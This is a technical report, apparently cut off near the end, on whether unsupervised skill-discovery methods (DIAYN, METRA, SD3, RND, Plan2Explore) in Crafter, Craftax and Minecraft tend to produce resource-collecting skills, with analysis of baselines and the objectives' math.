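# Unsupervised skill discovery in Crafter and Minecraft, and whether the discovered skills are mostly collecting

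## Crafting worlds, learned skills and what counts as collecting

Crafter, Craftax and Minecraft are computer games in which a player gathers raw materials, makes tools from them and uses the tools to reach further materials. Researchers use all three as test environments for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Some of them study skill discovery, in which the agent learns reusable behaviours, such as finding food or cutting wood, without a person specifying each one. Since gathering is central to these games, it would not be surprising if many of the discovered skills were gathering skills. Finding out whether gathering skills are more common than the games alone would lead us to expect requires counting them, and the count depends on the rules of the game, what a skill is, and what a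 given paper means by "unsupervised".

### An episode of Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter as a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. Each episode of play starts in a newly generated world of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. At each step, the agent receives only one small colour image. Most of the image is an overhead map of the surrounding cells, reaching four cells east and west of the agent and three north and south. The inventory appears below the map and shows the agent's levels of health, food, water and rest, followed by the materials and tools it holds. The agent has to learn to read the inventory from the pixels.

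In Crafter, the agent picks one of 17 actions at every step. Four move it, one does nothing and one puts it to sleep. A single action, "Do", acts on whatever is in front of the agent, so the same command cuts a tree, mines a rock, drinks from a lake or hits a zombie. The other ten each place or make one thing, and they have no effect if the agent lacks the ingredients.

The agent's food, water and rest levels fall over time. It restores them by eating cows or ripe plants, drinking and sleeping, and it starts to lose health if any of them reaches zero. Zombies, skeletons and lava also do damage. The episode ends when health runs out or after 10,000 steps. Hafner built in these threats because in many earlier environments an agent could survive by doing nothing.

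The route to a diamond illustrates the tech tree, the order in which materials make tools and tools give access to further materials. The agent cuts wood with its bare hands and uses some of it to make a table. Beside the table it makes a wood pickaxe, which can mine stone and coal. It then makes a furnace from stone, and a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron, from wood and stone. With a table and a furnace both nearby, it uses wood, coal and iron to make an iron pickaxe, the only tool that can mine diamond. *CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025), a set of datasets and models for Crafter research, gives the recipes in a form written for a planning program. The shortest route under those recipes takes five units of wood, two of stone, one of coal and one of iron, so the agent collects ten items, including the diamond, and makes or places five.

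Hafner marks progress with 22 achievements, milestones that an agent can unlock in any episode. Sorted by the verb in their names, they look like this:

| Verb | Achievements | Number | Share of the 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | coal, diamond, drink, iron, sapling, stone, wood | 7 | 32% |
| Make | a pickaxe and a sword, each in wood, stone and iron | 6 | 27% |
| Place | furnace, plant, stone, table | 4 | 18% |
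| Defeat | skeleton, zombie | 2 | 9% |
| Eat | cow, plant | 2 | 9% |
| Wake Up | waking after sleep | 1 | 5% |

The task reward, meaning the reward that the designer supplies for progress, is +1 for each achievement the first time the agent unlocks it in an episode. A smaller component takes away 0.1 for each point of health lost and gives 0.1 for each point regained. Researchers then report a success rate for each achievement: the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once, over a budget of one million steps. A summary score combines the 22 success rates $s_i$ as

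$$S = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\Big) - 1.$$

Because of the logarithm, raising the success rate on a rare achievement from 0% to 1% increases the score far more than raising it on a common one from 90% to 95%. The score therefore rewards breadth and doesn't show what kind of thing an agent mostly does. Working that out requires the success rate for each achievement.

### Craftax and Minecraft

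Crafter runs slowly, so Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, rewrote it in JAX, a Python library that compiles programs for graphics processors. Their version, Craftax-Classic, keeps the 17 actions and 22 achievements and changes only details: it shapes the terrain with a slightly different noise function and caps the number of creatures alive at once. It can also give the agent a list of numbers instead of an image, so the agent doesn't have to read its inventory from pixels. In their speed test, Craftax-Classic ran at about 406,000 steps per second during training, against 1,580 for Crafter. The rules are similar enough to compare results from the two, but the amount of training often differs, since Matthews and colleagues train for a billion steps and the original protocol allows a million.

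Full Craftax, from the same paper, is a much larger game, with nine floors, 43 actions, 19 kinds of creature, and spells, potions and armour. The paper reports 65 achievements in its text, but its list has 67, and the listed rewards add up to the stated maximum of 226 only if all 67 count. Nine of the 67 are named "Collect", Crafter's seven plus sapphire and ruby.

Minecraft is three-dimensional, and players see it through a camera they must steer. Hafner complained that it was unclear by what metric to judge agents there, and researchers have generally had to choose their own tasks. The depth of the tech tree is similar in the two games. Park and colleagues count 11 types of item that a player needs before a diamond in Minecraft and nine in Crafter. But collecting takes many more steps in Minecraft. Their median for obtaining a first diamond is 23,975 steps in Minecraft and 712 in Crafter,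 and for a first piece of wood it is 280 steps in Minecraft and nine in Crafter. (The comparison is rough, because the Minecraft medians come from an earlier study and the Crafter ones from an agent they trained.) This matters for skill discovery because a behaviour that lasts 50 steps can include several acts of collecting in Crafter but will usually be too short for even one in Minecraft.

### Skills, options and rewards

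A skill is a learned, multi-step behaviour that the agent can invoke as a unit. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that the field mostly uses the word informally and adopts the option as its formal counterpart. An option is a triple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the option may start. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta(s)$ gives the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$. A high-level policy chooses one option, waits for it to stop and then chooses the next.

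In Crafter, a wood-cutting option might start in any state with a tree in view, walk to the tree and apply "Do", and stop once the inventory gains one piece of wood. If the option instead stops only when the inventory holds nine pieces, the movements stay much the same, but the option becomes a stockpiling skill. The termination condition $\beta$ alone may therefore determine whether a skill fetches what the agent needs or builds up a reserve.

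Researchers often simplify two of an option's three parts by letting it start anywhere and stopping it after a fixed number of steps, which leaves only the policy to learn. The policy often learns from an option reward, a signal internal to the agent and separate from the task reward. In some methods this reward refers to a recognisable goal ("hold one more stone"), which also labels the skill. In others the skill is just an index or a vector, and training ensures only that different values lead to distinguishable behaviour. Someone then has to watch what each skill does and decide whether to call it collecting. Much of what follows depends on this after-the-fact labelling.

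An intrinsic reward is any training signal that the learning method computes itself, either in place of the task reward or in addition to it. Matthews and colleagues describe the usual kind as a bonus for reaching states that are novel by some heuristic. In random network distillation, for example, one network is trained to predict the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. Its error is large on images unlike those it has trained on, and this error serves as the reward. Here, an agent is called reward-free if it trains without task reward, though it may still receive an intrinsic reward at every step.

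### Four meanings of "unsupervised"

Papers on crafting games use "unsupervised" to describe at least four setups, which differ in how much the designers' idea of progress influences training.

The strictest setting is training with no task reward at all. Hafner set up a separate Crafter benchmark for this, in which agents learn only from intrinsic objectives and achievements are used only to evaluate them afterwards. If such an agent collects a great deal, the +1 reward for a new achievement cannot be the cause, so the cause must be the intrinsic objective, the game, or the interaction between them.

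Other methods do use the task reward, and count as unsupervised because nobody tells the agent which achievement it has just unlocked. Crafter keeps a tally of achievements, but the benchmark forbids the agent to observe it, so the agent receives a reward of +1 without being told what it was for. It has to work out that some rewards followed cutting a tree and others followed placing a table. The resulting skills may well count as discovered, but they are bound to follow the designers' list of 22 rewarded achievements, seven of which are for collecting.

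Other methods learn skills from recordings of play that have no labels marking where one skill ends and the next begins. These methods can train without the designers' reward, but the skills learned still depend on what the recorded players were trying to do, so recordings of people who spent their time digging will yield digging skills.

Finally, a language model can write the goals. No person then specifies the skills, and the agent may never see the task reward, but the model was trained on a lot of text about similar games. Park and colleagues found that their language model's plans for Crafter sometimes treated tables and furnaces as things the agent could pick up and carry, as in Minecraft, although in Crafter they stay where the agent puts them. When a language model writes a goal such as "collect wood", the goal may likewise reflect what people have written about Minecraft more than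 anything the agent discovered.

The overview by Klissarov and colleagues sorts discovery methods along similar lines, by whether the agent learns from its own online experience, from an existing dataset or with the help of a foundation model (a large pre-trained model, typically of language). It groups methods with and without task reward together under online experience. This report separates them because, in the methods with task reward, the designers reward collecting.

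### The counting problem

A collection skill is a skill whose characteristic result is more of some material in the agent's inventory. Collection share is collection's part of a stated total. Where a paper lists the skills that a method found, the total is the number of skills. Where a paper gives only success rates, one can take the sum of the rates for the "Collect" achievements and divide by the sum for all 22:

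$$\text{collection share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{Collect}} s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{22} s_i}.$$

Drinking is hard to classify. Crafter names it "Collect Drink" and shows the water level in the inventory, but the agent needs water to survive and cannot build with it or store a useful amount for later. It seems best to calculate the share of collecting with and without drinking wherever the difference affects the answer. Of the 22 achievements on Crafter's list, seven (32%) are collection if drinking counts and six (27%) if it doesn't.

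The share of a method's skills that are for collecting means little by itself. Suppose a method finds ten skills and four of them, including drinking, are for collecting. If each skill were an independent draw from Crafter's achievement list, four or more would be collection skills about 40% of the time. A claim that a method finds collection skills disproportionately therefore needs a baseline, which is the share we would expect from an agent with no special tendency to collect. There are four reasonable ways to choose this baseline, and they measure different things.

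The achievement list is the simplest baseline and the easiest to shift by changing the game. It gives 32% for Crafter, assuming all achievements are equally likely. In full Craftax, nine of the 67 achievements are "Collect" achievements, or 13%, and they account for only about 6% of the available reward because the game gives more reward for harder achievements. An agent that collects about as much as Crafter's list predicts could therefore seem to collect unusually often when compared with Craftax's list.

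The list also leaves out the order in which achievements become possible. An agent can collect wood, saplings and water without tools or materials, but all ten "Make" and "Place" achievements use up something it must collect first. Within an episode, the agent cannot place a stone before collecting one, so the success rate for Place Stone cannot exceed the rate for Collect Stone. Collecting makes up a larger share of the achievements needed for goals further along the tech tree. An agent that does only what it needs to make a wood pickaxe unlocks three achievements, one of them for collecting. An agent that does only what it needs to get a diamond unlocks ten, five of them for collecting. An agent that pursued a single diamond with perfect efficiency and gathered no surplus would therefore still have a 50% share of collecting achievements.

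Comparing a method with a random agent, which picks among the 17 actions by chance, corrects for how easy each achievement is to reach by accident. In Hafner's tests, the random agent picked up a sapling in about half of its episodes and never mined stone. If a skill-discovery method has the same collection share as the random agent, there is little reason to think the method favors collecting. But random agents barely get past the first steps of the tech tree, so a learning agent that gets further will have a different mix of achievements for that reason alone.

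An agent trained on the task reward provides a baseline for competent play, since it earns the same +1 for a sword as for a lump of coal. Its collection share depends heavily on how long it trains. After a million steps, none of the rewarded agents in the original paper had learned to collect iron. After a billion steps in Craftax-Classic, the agent of Matthews and colleagues reliably unlocked every achievement except collecting a diamond, which it did somewhat less reliably, and eating a ripe plant, which it rarely did. As every success rate approaches 100%, the collection share must approach 32% however the agent spends its time, so comparing collection shares is informative only for agents that are still some way from mastering the game.

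Human play is the last possible baseline. Hafner recorded 100 games by five experts, who had the instructions and several hours of practice. The players knew the rules and pursued their own goals, and they got far enough into the tech tree to reach iron and diamonds. But five players is a small sample, and an agent without a task reward starts without knowing the rules. Probably no single baseline should decide the matter. A collection share above all four would be much better evidence than one above only the list's.

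### First unlocks, stockpiles and the names of things

The success rate records only whether an agent unlocked an achievement at least once in an episode, and even a good baseline doesn't change that. An agent that cuts one tree per episode and an agent that cuts trees all day both score 100% for Collect Wood. The task reward has the same limit, since an achievement adds to it only when first unlocked. High success rates on the "Collect" achievements are thus evidence that an agent gathers many kinds of thing, but they don't measure hoarding, which is closer to what people mean by "acquisitive".

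The two can come apart in practice, as the work of Park and colleagues illustrates. They trained two expert agents to produce recordings of play. Both received the ordinary Crafter reward with a heavy penalty for dying. The one they call the Gathering expert got an additional 0.1 for every item by which its inventory grew:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{base}} + 0.1\sum_{j=1}^{12}\max(I_{t,j}-I_{t-1,j},\,0) - 10\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{death}\}_t,$$

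where $I_{t,j}$ is the number of items of type $j$ that the agent holds at step $t$. They also had to charge the agent for each item it lost by placing it, since otherwise it could have earned without limit by putting down a stone and mining it again. So a wish for quantity had to go into the reward separately, and even then it needed a patch before it described anything like accumulation. The resulting habit was of limited use for making things. An agent that learned to follow instructions on top of the Gathering expert's recordings alone obtained an iron pickaxe in 11% of trials, against 28% for one that started from the recordings of the other expert. Half of the published recordings come from the Gathering expert, which anyone who extracts skills from them should bear in mind.

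The other limit is that the categories are debatable. Of the twelve item types in that formula, six are materials and six are tools. If anything that adds to the inventory counts as collecting, the six "Make" achievements belong with the six for materials, and the list baseline for Crafter rises from 27% to 55%. The definition of a collection skill given above excludes tools because turning wood into a pickaxe uses up a stock and does not add to it. That is defensible, but other people have categorized activities differently. The rules that Park and colleagues wrote for their planner put drinking under "Gathering", eating a cow under "Survival" and waking up under "Farming/Building". In full Craftax, "Find Bow" and "Open Chest" are also debatable, because they bring the agent new possessions without the word "Collect" in their names.

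Hafner considered grouping Crafter's 22 achievements by the abilities they test, such as memory or exploration, but decided against it because any grouping would be subjective. He expected the right groups to become clearer as more researchers used the game. His objection applies at least as strongly to dividing the achievements into collecting and everything else. He chose the names to mark recognisable milestones and had no reason to consider whether drinking from a lake and mining a diamond are the same kind of act.

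## What skill-discovery objectives reward, and whether that favours collecting

The intrinsic rewards that researchers use are not defined in terms of the agent's inventory, so they don't explicitly reward collecting. Some are high when an observer can tell one skill from another, some grow with the distance a skill covers, and some are high in unfamiliar situations. One can work out much of what each would lead to in Crafter without running experiments.

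### DIAYN and the guessing game

Much of the later work on skill discovery builds on DIAYN, a method that *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta et al., 2018) introduced for learning skills without any task reward. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a skill number $z$ at random, and the agent uses that skill until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, estimates which skill is running from each state the agent visits. The agent's reward is higher when the discriminator assigns a high probability to the correct skill, so training pushes different skills towards different states.

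The reward comes from an objective with three parts. The main one is the mutual information between states $S$ and skills $Z$, written $I(S;Z)$, which measures how much the state reveals about the skill. It equals $\mathcal{H}[Z] - \mathcal{H}[Z \mid S]$, the uncertainty about the skill before seeing the state minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the nat, and a choice among $n$ equally likely skills contains $\ln n$ nats of uncertainty. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues also wanted the states to give the skill away, and not the actions, because an observer can't see an action that changes nothing. They therefore subtracted $I(A;Z \mid S)$, the information that actions $A$ add once the state is known. Finally, they added the entropy of the actions, so that skills would behave as randomly as they could while remaining recognisable:

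$$\mathcal{F} = I(S;Z) + \mathcal{H}[A \mid S] - I(A;Z \mid S).$$

Writing both information terms as differences of entropies makes $\mathcal{H}[A \mid S]$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{H}[Z] - \mathcal{H}[Z \mid S] + \mathcal{H}[A \mid S, Z].$$

$\mathcal{H}[Z]$ is largest when every skill is equally likely, so DIAYN fixes $p(z)$ as a uniform distribution. An earlier method learned $p(z)$ instead. In the comparison by Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, it soon sampled only a handful of skills, because the skills that were already diverse got most of the training. The underlying learning algorithm raises $\mathcal{H}[A \mid S, Z]$ by adding a small bonus for unpredictable actions.

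That leaves $\mathcal{H}[Z \mid S]$, which depends on $p(z \mid s)$, the true probability that skill $z$ is running given state $s$. Computing this exactly would mean summing over all states and skills, so the discriminator's estimate $q_\phi(z \mid s)$ takes its place. On average no estimate can assign the right skill a higher log-probability than the true distribution does, and the substitution therefore gives a lower bound:

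$$I(S;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z),\, s \sim \pi(z)}\big[\log q_\phi(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big].$$

The expression inside the brackets is the reward that the agent receives at each step:

$$r_z(s) = \log q_\phi(z \mid s) - \log p(z).$$

The reward is zero if the discriminator does no better than chance, $\ln n$ if it is certain and right, and negative if it is confident and wrong. On simulated robots, this reward alone produced running, hopping and flips.

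### Eight skills and a stock of wood

Suppose an agent in Crafter has eight skills, and they differ only in how much wood the agent holds. Skill 0 holds none, skill 1 holds one piece, and so on up to skill 7. Once the discriminator can read the count with certainty, each skill earns

$$\ln 1 - \ln \tfrac{1}{8} = \ln 8 \approx 2.08 \text{ nats per step.}$$

Now suppose that the eight skills instead occupy eight different regions of the map, and that the discriminator can recognise the regions. Each skill again receives 2.08 nats, so a skill that stands in the north-east corner receives the same reward as the skill with no wood and the skill with seven pieces. DIAYN's objective therefore rewards differences between inventories, regardless of their size.

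Crafter also limits how much wood the agent can hold. The rules that Park and colleagues wrote for their planner give a limit of nine of each item, and the number icons in Hafner's (2021) released code run from 1 to 9. The amount of wood held, from zero to nine, can therefore distinguish at most ten skills, for a maximum of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. With 16 skills the maximum would be $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ nats, and the agent could approach it only if the skills also differed in something else, such as saplings, tools or surroundings.

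The calculation so far slightly overstates the reward for larger stocks. Every episode begins with an empty inventory, and DIAYN applies its discriminator to every state, so skill 7 looks like skill 0, then skill 1, and so on until it has collected seven pieces. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and each piece of wood takes ten steps to get, which is close to the median for a trained agent's first piece. If the discriminator receives only the wood count and makes the best possible guess, skill 0 earns an average of 1.55 nats per step and skill 7 earns 0.45. If the episode lasts the full 10,000 steps, the averages are 2.07 and 2.03, so the difference almost disappears. Skills that occupy map regions also lose reward while travelling, but the loss is similar for all of them unless one region is the starting point.

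The bonus for random actions favours the same outcome, though probably only slightly. An agent with an empty inventory can try any "Make" or "Place" action without effect, but one that must keep seven pieces of wood has to avoid placing a table, which would use up some of them.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues note that one can read their objective as maximising the "empowerment" of an agent whose actions are skills. Empowerment here means how strongly the agent's choices determine the states it reaches, not how many resources it accumulates. A choice between a full inventory and an empty one counts no more than any other choice between two recognisable outcomes.

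### Which skills mutual information can find

The example assumes a set of skills and then computes their reward. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) asks which skills an ideal learner would choose if it maximised only mutual information. The paper represents each policy as a point given by the share of time it spends in each state, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. In a world with three states, all the points lie inside a triangle. The achievable points form a polytope, a solid shape with flat sides and corners, and mixing any two of them gives another achievable point. A reward function that depends on the state corresponds to a direction in this space, and some corner is optimal for it.

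"The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning" proves that the skills which maximise mutual information lie at corners of the set of achievable state distributions, so each is optimal for some reward function. In Crafter, "hold as much wood as possible" would be optimal for a reward that grows with wood, and "never touch a tree" for a reward that penalises wood. The theorem allows both skills and does not favour either.

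They also prove that the ideal learner doesn't find every optimal policy. Under a mild regularity condition, it learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states, while the number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. In one of their examples with three states, the optimum uses only two skills. The upper limit is unlikely to matter in Crafter, where the possible states vastly outnumber the skills anyone would train. But the result still means that failing to find a particular skill, such as hoarding wood, is weak evidence that no reward would favour it.

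Another of their lemmas is more directly relevant to collecting. In the ideal solution, every skill in use is equally far from the average behaviour of all the skills, where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With a perfect discriminator, a skill's average reward under DIAYN equals this divergence. In the 100-step example, the values were 1.55 for the skill with no wood and 0.45 for the skill with seven pieces (skill 7), so the eight skills are not yet at the optimum. An algorithm that could adjust $p(z)$ would use skill 7 less often, which would raise its divergence, or drop it altogether. DIAYN can't do this because it fixes $p(z)$, but it can retrain skill 7 to do something that the discriminator recognises sooner.

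The main theorem is more favourable to mutual information. The skills' average state distribution is the best starting point for learning an unknown task, because it minimises the sum of regret on the worst possible reward function and a penalty for changing behaviour. The proof assumes that the agent adapts by moving directly through the space of state distributions, which Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine call a somewhat unrealistic model of learning. The worst case covers every reward function of the state, including those that penalise holding anything. The result therefore doesn't depend on resources being useful for most goals, unlike the theorems on power-seeking, which concern what optimal behaviour has in common across many goals.

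### Why inventories might stand out anyway

An objective with no preference for wood could still produce wood-gathering skills if wood were the easiest thing to recognise, and several features of Crafter make this plausible. The agent sees only a small part of a world that is new in every episode, and Hafner forbids it to see its coordinates. A single image therefore rarely shows whether the agent is in the north-east, so the eight map-region skills in the example would earn much less than 2.08 nats unless the regions differed in terrain. The inventory, however, is visible in every image and uses the same icons in every world.

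Earlier research on skill discovery also ran into the problem of location. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) coloured the floor in their tests with robots that see only camera images so that the agent could infer where it was, but Crafter has no such floor.

Inventories also persist. DIAYN gives a reward at every step, so wood picked up early can identify the skill for the rest of the episode, whereas a blow against a zombie is visible only briefly. The agent also controls its inventory. Darkness and the movements of animals vary whichever skill is running, so they help little in telling skills apart.

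However, these arguments apply to all possessions, including tools. A wood pickaxe has its own icon and stays in the inventory. The water level is also displayed, but it falls over time, so the agent has to keep drinking for a drinking skill to remain recognisable. We should therefore expect any bias towards possessions to produce more "Make" skills as well as more "Collect" skills. Making a pickaxe requires gathering wood first, so whoever labels the skills would have to decide how to label one that does both.

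But there are much easier ways for skills to become distinguishable. Hafner's code has separate images of the player facing up, down, left and right. Four skills that each keep facing a different way can become distinguishable in about one step, and would earn up to $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. Adding four more skills that face the same four ways while holding one piece of wood gives eight distinguishable skills worth 2.08 nats each, and none of them holds more than one piece. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general weakness of DIAYN, whose learned skills often differ only slightly because neural networks easily pick up tiny numerical differences.

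DIAYN also gives the agent little reason to look for materials it has never found. Its discriminator can only separate behaviours that already occur, and Hafner's random agent never mined stone. In a maze experiment in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), for example, DIAYN's skills followed clearly distinguishable paths after 250,000 steps, but none had reached the far side.

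DIAYN in Crafter would probably produce skills that differ in their direction of movement, their surroundings and perhaps whether they collect one or two pieces of wood. Movement skills should have a larger advantage over collecting skills in Minecraft, because the first piece of wood takes far longer to get there.

### Distance and coverage

METRA, the method that Park, Rybkin and Levine proposed, tries to fix the problem of tiny differences. Mutual information depends only on whether skills are distinguishable, and once they are, making them more different adds nothing. METRA replaces it with a measure that also takes account of how far apart the states are:

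$$I_{\mathcal{W}}(S;Z) = \mathcal{W}\big(p(s,z),\; p(s)\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{W}$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how much probability one must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it has to move. METRA measures the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other, which makes sense even when the agent sees only images.

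To get a usable reward, Park, Rybkin and Levine rewrite the Wasserstein distance as a search for a scoring function that can't change faster than the distance allows. They build this function from a learned map $\phi$, which assigns each state a position in a small space, and they consider only the final state of an episode. The skill $z$ becomes a direction in that space, and the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

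$$r(s,z,s') = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z, \qquad \text{with } \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s') \rVert \le 1 \text{ for neighbouring states.}$$

When the rewards are added up over an episode, the intermediate positions cancel and leave $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^{\top} z$, the progress from the first state to the last in the direction of the skill. The constraint limits the distance between two states on the map to the number of steps between them. An agent can therefore earn a large total only by reaching states that are many steps from where it started.

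This changes the wood example. At ten steps per piece, holding one piece is about ten steps from the start and holding seven is about 70, so the map could place the second state seven times as far away. Walking can add only limited distance, because the trip from the middle of the map to a corner takes about 64 steps. The trained agent of Park and colleagues took a median of 712 steps to get a diamond. Measured in steps, the most distant states in Crafter are probably at the end of the tech tree, and an agent would have to collect a lot to reach them.

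This argument is weaker for stockpiles, because METRA's map treats distance as the same in both directions. The distance between two states therefore can't exceed the shorter of the two trips between them. Gathering seven pieces of wood may take 70 steps, but the agent can use them up on tables much faster, which limits how far apart the map can put a full stock and an empty one. A tool can't be unmade, so only the number of steps needed to make it limits the distance. As published, then, METRA seems more likely to favour tools than stocks of wood. Park, Rybkin and Levine acknowledge that their approach may be too restrictive where trips are very asymmetric, and suggest using an asymmetric distance instead, which would make stockpiling more rewarding.

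All of this is a prediction. METRA was tested in five simulated robot environments, and it assumes a fixed world that the agent can observe completely, while Crafter's world is neither fixed nor completely observable.

Rho and colleagues' survey of related methods shows that the choice of distance largely determines which skills an objective rewards. LSD measures Euclidean distance between states. In a Crafter image, going from one piece of wood to seven changes a single digit, while one step to the left shifts the whole map, so LSD on images should favour walking. Rho and colleagues report a similar complaint about robots, that Euclidean distance tends to favour easy changes, such as moving the robot's own arm, over moving the object in front of it. A later method, CSD, treats improbable transitions as long, so obtaining iron in Crafter would count as a very long one. Rho and colleagues'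 own method compares descriptions of states written by a language model. Their prompts determine which features the descriptions mention, so a prompt about possessions would presumably lead to skills that change possessions.

The method of Xiao and colleagues, SD3, adds coverage in another way. With $d_z(s)$ as the probability that skill $z$ visits state $s$, its first objective is

$$I_{\text{SD3}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\lambda\, d_z(s)}{\lambda\, d_z(s)\,p(z) + \sum_{z' \neq z} d_{z'}(s)\,p(z')}\right].$$

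If $\lambda = 1$, this equals the mutual information between states and skills, and for larger values it exceeds the mutual information by at most $\ln \lambda$. Eight perfectly separated skills still get a reward of $\ln 8$ each for any $\lambda$, so the skill with no wood again gets the same reward as the one with seven pieces.

SD3's other reward is high in states that the current skill has rarely visited and falls towards zero with repeated visits. SD3 estimates novelty separately for each skill, so a skill that has never held stone can earn this reward for mining it, even if another skill has mined stone many times. The separation reward then pushes the two skills apart again, perhaps into different combinations of materials. Xiao and colleagues tested SD3 in mazes and on simulated robots, so its behaviour with an inventory is also an open question.

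### Novelty, and how it wears off

Random network distillation (RND) trains a single exploring policy and doesn't divide its behaviour into skills. As Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, define it, the bonus for an observation $x$ is

$$i(x) = \lVert \hat{f}(x;\theta) - f(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the fixed random network and $\hat{f}$ is the network that learns to imitate it. Burda and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to check that the error shrinks with practice: the more examples of a digit the predictor had trained on, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit.

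The effect on wood is easier to calculate with a simpler bonus, $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a state the agent has visited $n$ times. Suppose that early in training the agent has spent 10,000 steps with no wood, 400 with one piece and four with seven pieces. The bonuses for these states are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. Larger stocks earn more here because they tend to be seen less often. The agent starts with no wood and gains one piece at a time, so it must hold six pieces before it can hold seven.

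The advantage is temporary. Once the agent has spent 10,000 steps at each count, every count earns a bonus of only 0.01, and the inventory limit of nine prevents it from reaching new counts. Combinations of items take longer to exhaust, since wood and saplings alone, the two materials an agent can gather without tools, have 100 combinations. Even so, the novelty bonus gives the agent no reason to keep what it has gathered, and spending wood on a first table also produces something new to see.

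Burda and colleagues trained agents on a novelty bonus alone, without access to the game's score, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of rooms, keys and locked doors. The agents found more than half of the rooms. Their scores rose for a while because they needed items such as keys to enter new rooms, but did not stay high once handling the objects had become repetitive. In another run, which did use the game's score, the bonus spiked when the agent picked up objects, among other events. Like a key, a pickaxe in Crafter gives the agent access to new sights, and a novelty bonus could lead it to collect for that reason alone.

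*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that the RND bonus eventually disappears as the predictor adapts, and *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to correct inconsistencies in the bonus's size. In Crafter, an agent that merely walks about may also keep earning the bonus, because new worlds and the visual noise that Hafner adds at night can provide unfamiliar images, so inventory changes would be only one source of the bonus.

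Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced, looks for situations whose outcome is uncertain. It trains several small networks to predict what the agent will see next, in compressed form, and uses their disagreement as the reward:

$$D(s_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s_t,a_t) - \bar{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\big)^2.$$

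Here $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar{\mu}$ is the average prediction, and $K$ was five in their experiments. The basic idea comes from *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019). Where the agent has plenty of experience, the networks have learned from similar data, so their predictions agree. They come to agree even about random events, because each network learns to predict the average outcome. Sekar and colleagues added planning, so their agent uses a learned model of the world to imagine where disagreement will be high and then goes there. RND can only calculate a bonus for a state after the agent has reached it.

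For collecting, this shifts the reward from unfamiliar inventories to unfamiliar results. The outcome is uncertain when the agent cuts its first few trees or first tries to mine iron with a new pickaxe. Cutting a tree when the inventory already holds nine pieces of wood may also produce some disagreement, until the networks learn that the count stays at nine. After that, collecting more wood earns no reward. In Hafner's reward-free benchmark, Plan2Explore and RND scored 2.1% and 2.0%, against 1.6% for random play, so probably neither had run out of new things to discover in the tech tree.

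### What each objective predicts

The objectives lead to different expectations about how much an agent will hold, and about what will happen as training goes on:

| Objective | Expected holdings | Expected change during training |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | Skills with little or no wood alongside any that hold more; many skills differ only in direction or surroundings | Little change once the discriminator can recognise every skill |
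| METRA | States that take many steps to reach, probably with more emphasis on tools than on stocks of wood | Skills move further along the tech tree, if they can find the way |
| SD3 | Several skills that gather, with different combinations of materials | Each skill broadens, then separates from the others again |
| RND | Unfamiliar inventories, which at first tend to be the larger ones | Interest in each material rises when the agent finds it and then fades |
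| Plan2Explore | Whatever follows from actions with uncertain results, including gathering and making | Interest fades once the results are predictable |

Success rates can't test most of these predictions, because they don't measure quantity. The most useful measurement would be the distribution of inventory counts for each skill at several points in training. If skills with seven or more pieces of wood greatly outnumbered skills with one or none, that would be hard to explain by DIAYN's objective but roughly what we would expect from METRA with an asymmetric distance. If large stocks appeared early and then became rare, novelty would be a more natural explanation.

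## Experiments in which agents received no task reward

Nobody appears to have published inventory counts of that kind for agents trained without task reward. The most detailed figures available are the success rates Hafner reported in 2021. They cover only two learning methods, and newer exploration methods have outperformed at least one of them. But he gave a rate for every achievement, which is enough to calculate a collection share and compare it with all four baselines.

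### Crafter's reward-free benchmark

Hafner tested RND, Plan2Explore and an agent that picks its actions at random. He trained each learning method with 10 random seeds for the benchmark's usual million steps. He built Plan2Explore on DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans inside it, and kept DreamerV2's settings. He also trained DreamerV2 on the task reward. Comparing Plan2Explore with DreamerV2 is useful because they share most of their design and differ mainly in what they are rewarded for.

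Both reward-free methods included reward from beyond the end of an episode in their estimates of future reward. An agent that died could continue to collect intrinsic reward in a new world, so staying alive had little value in itself.

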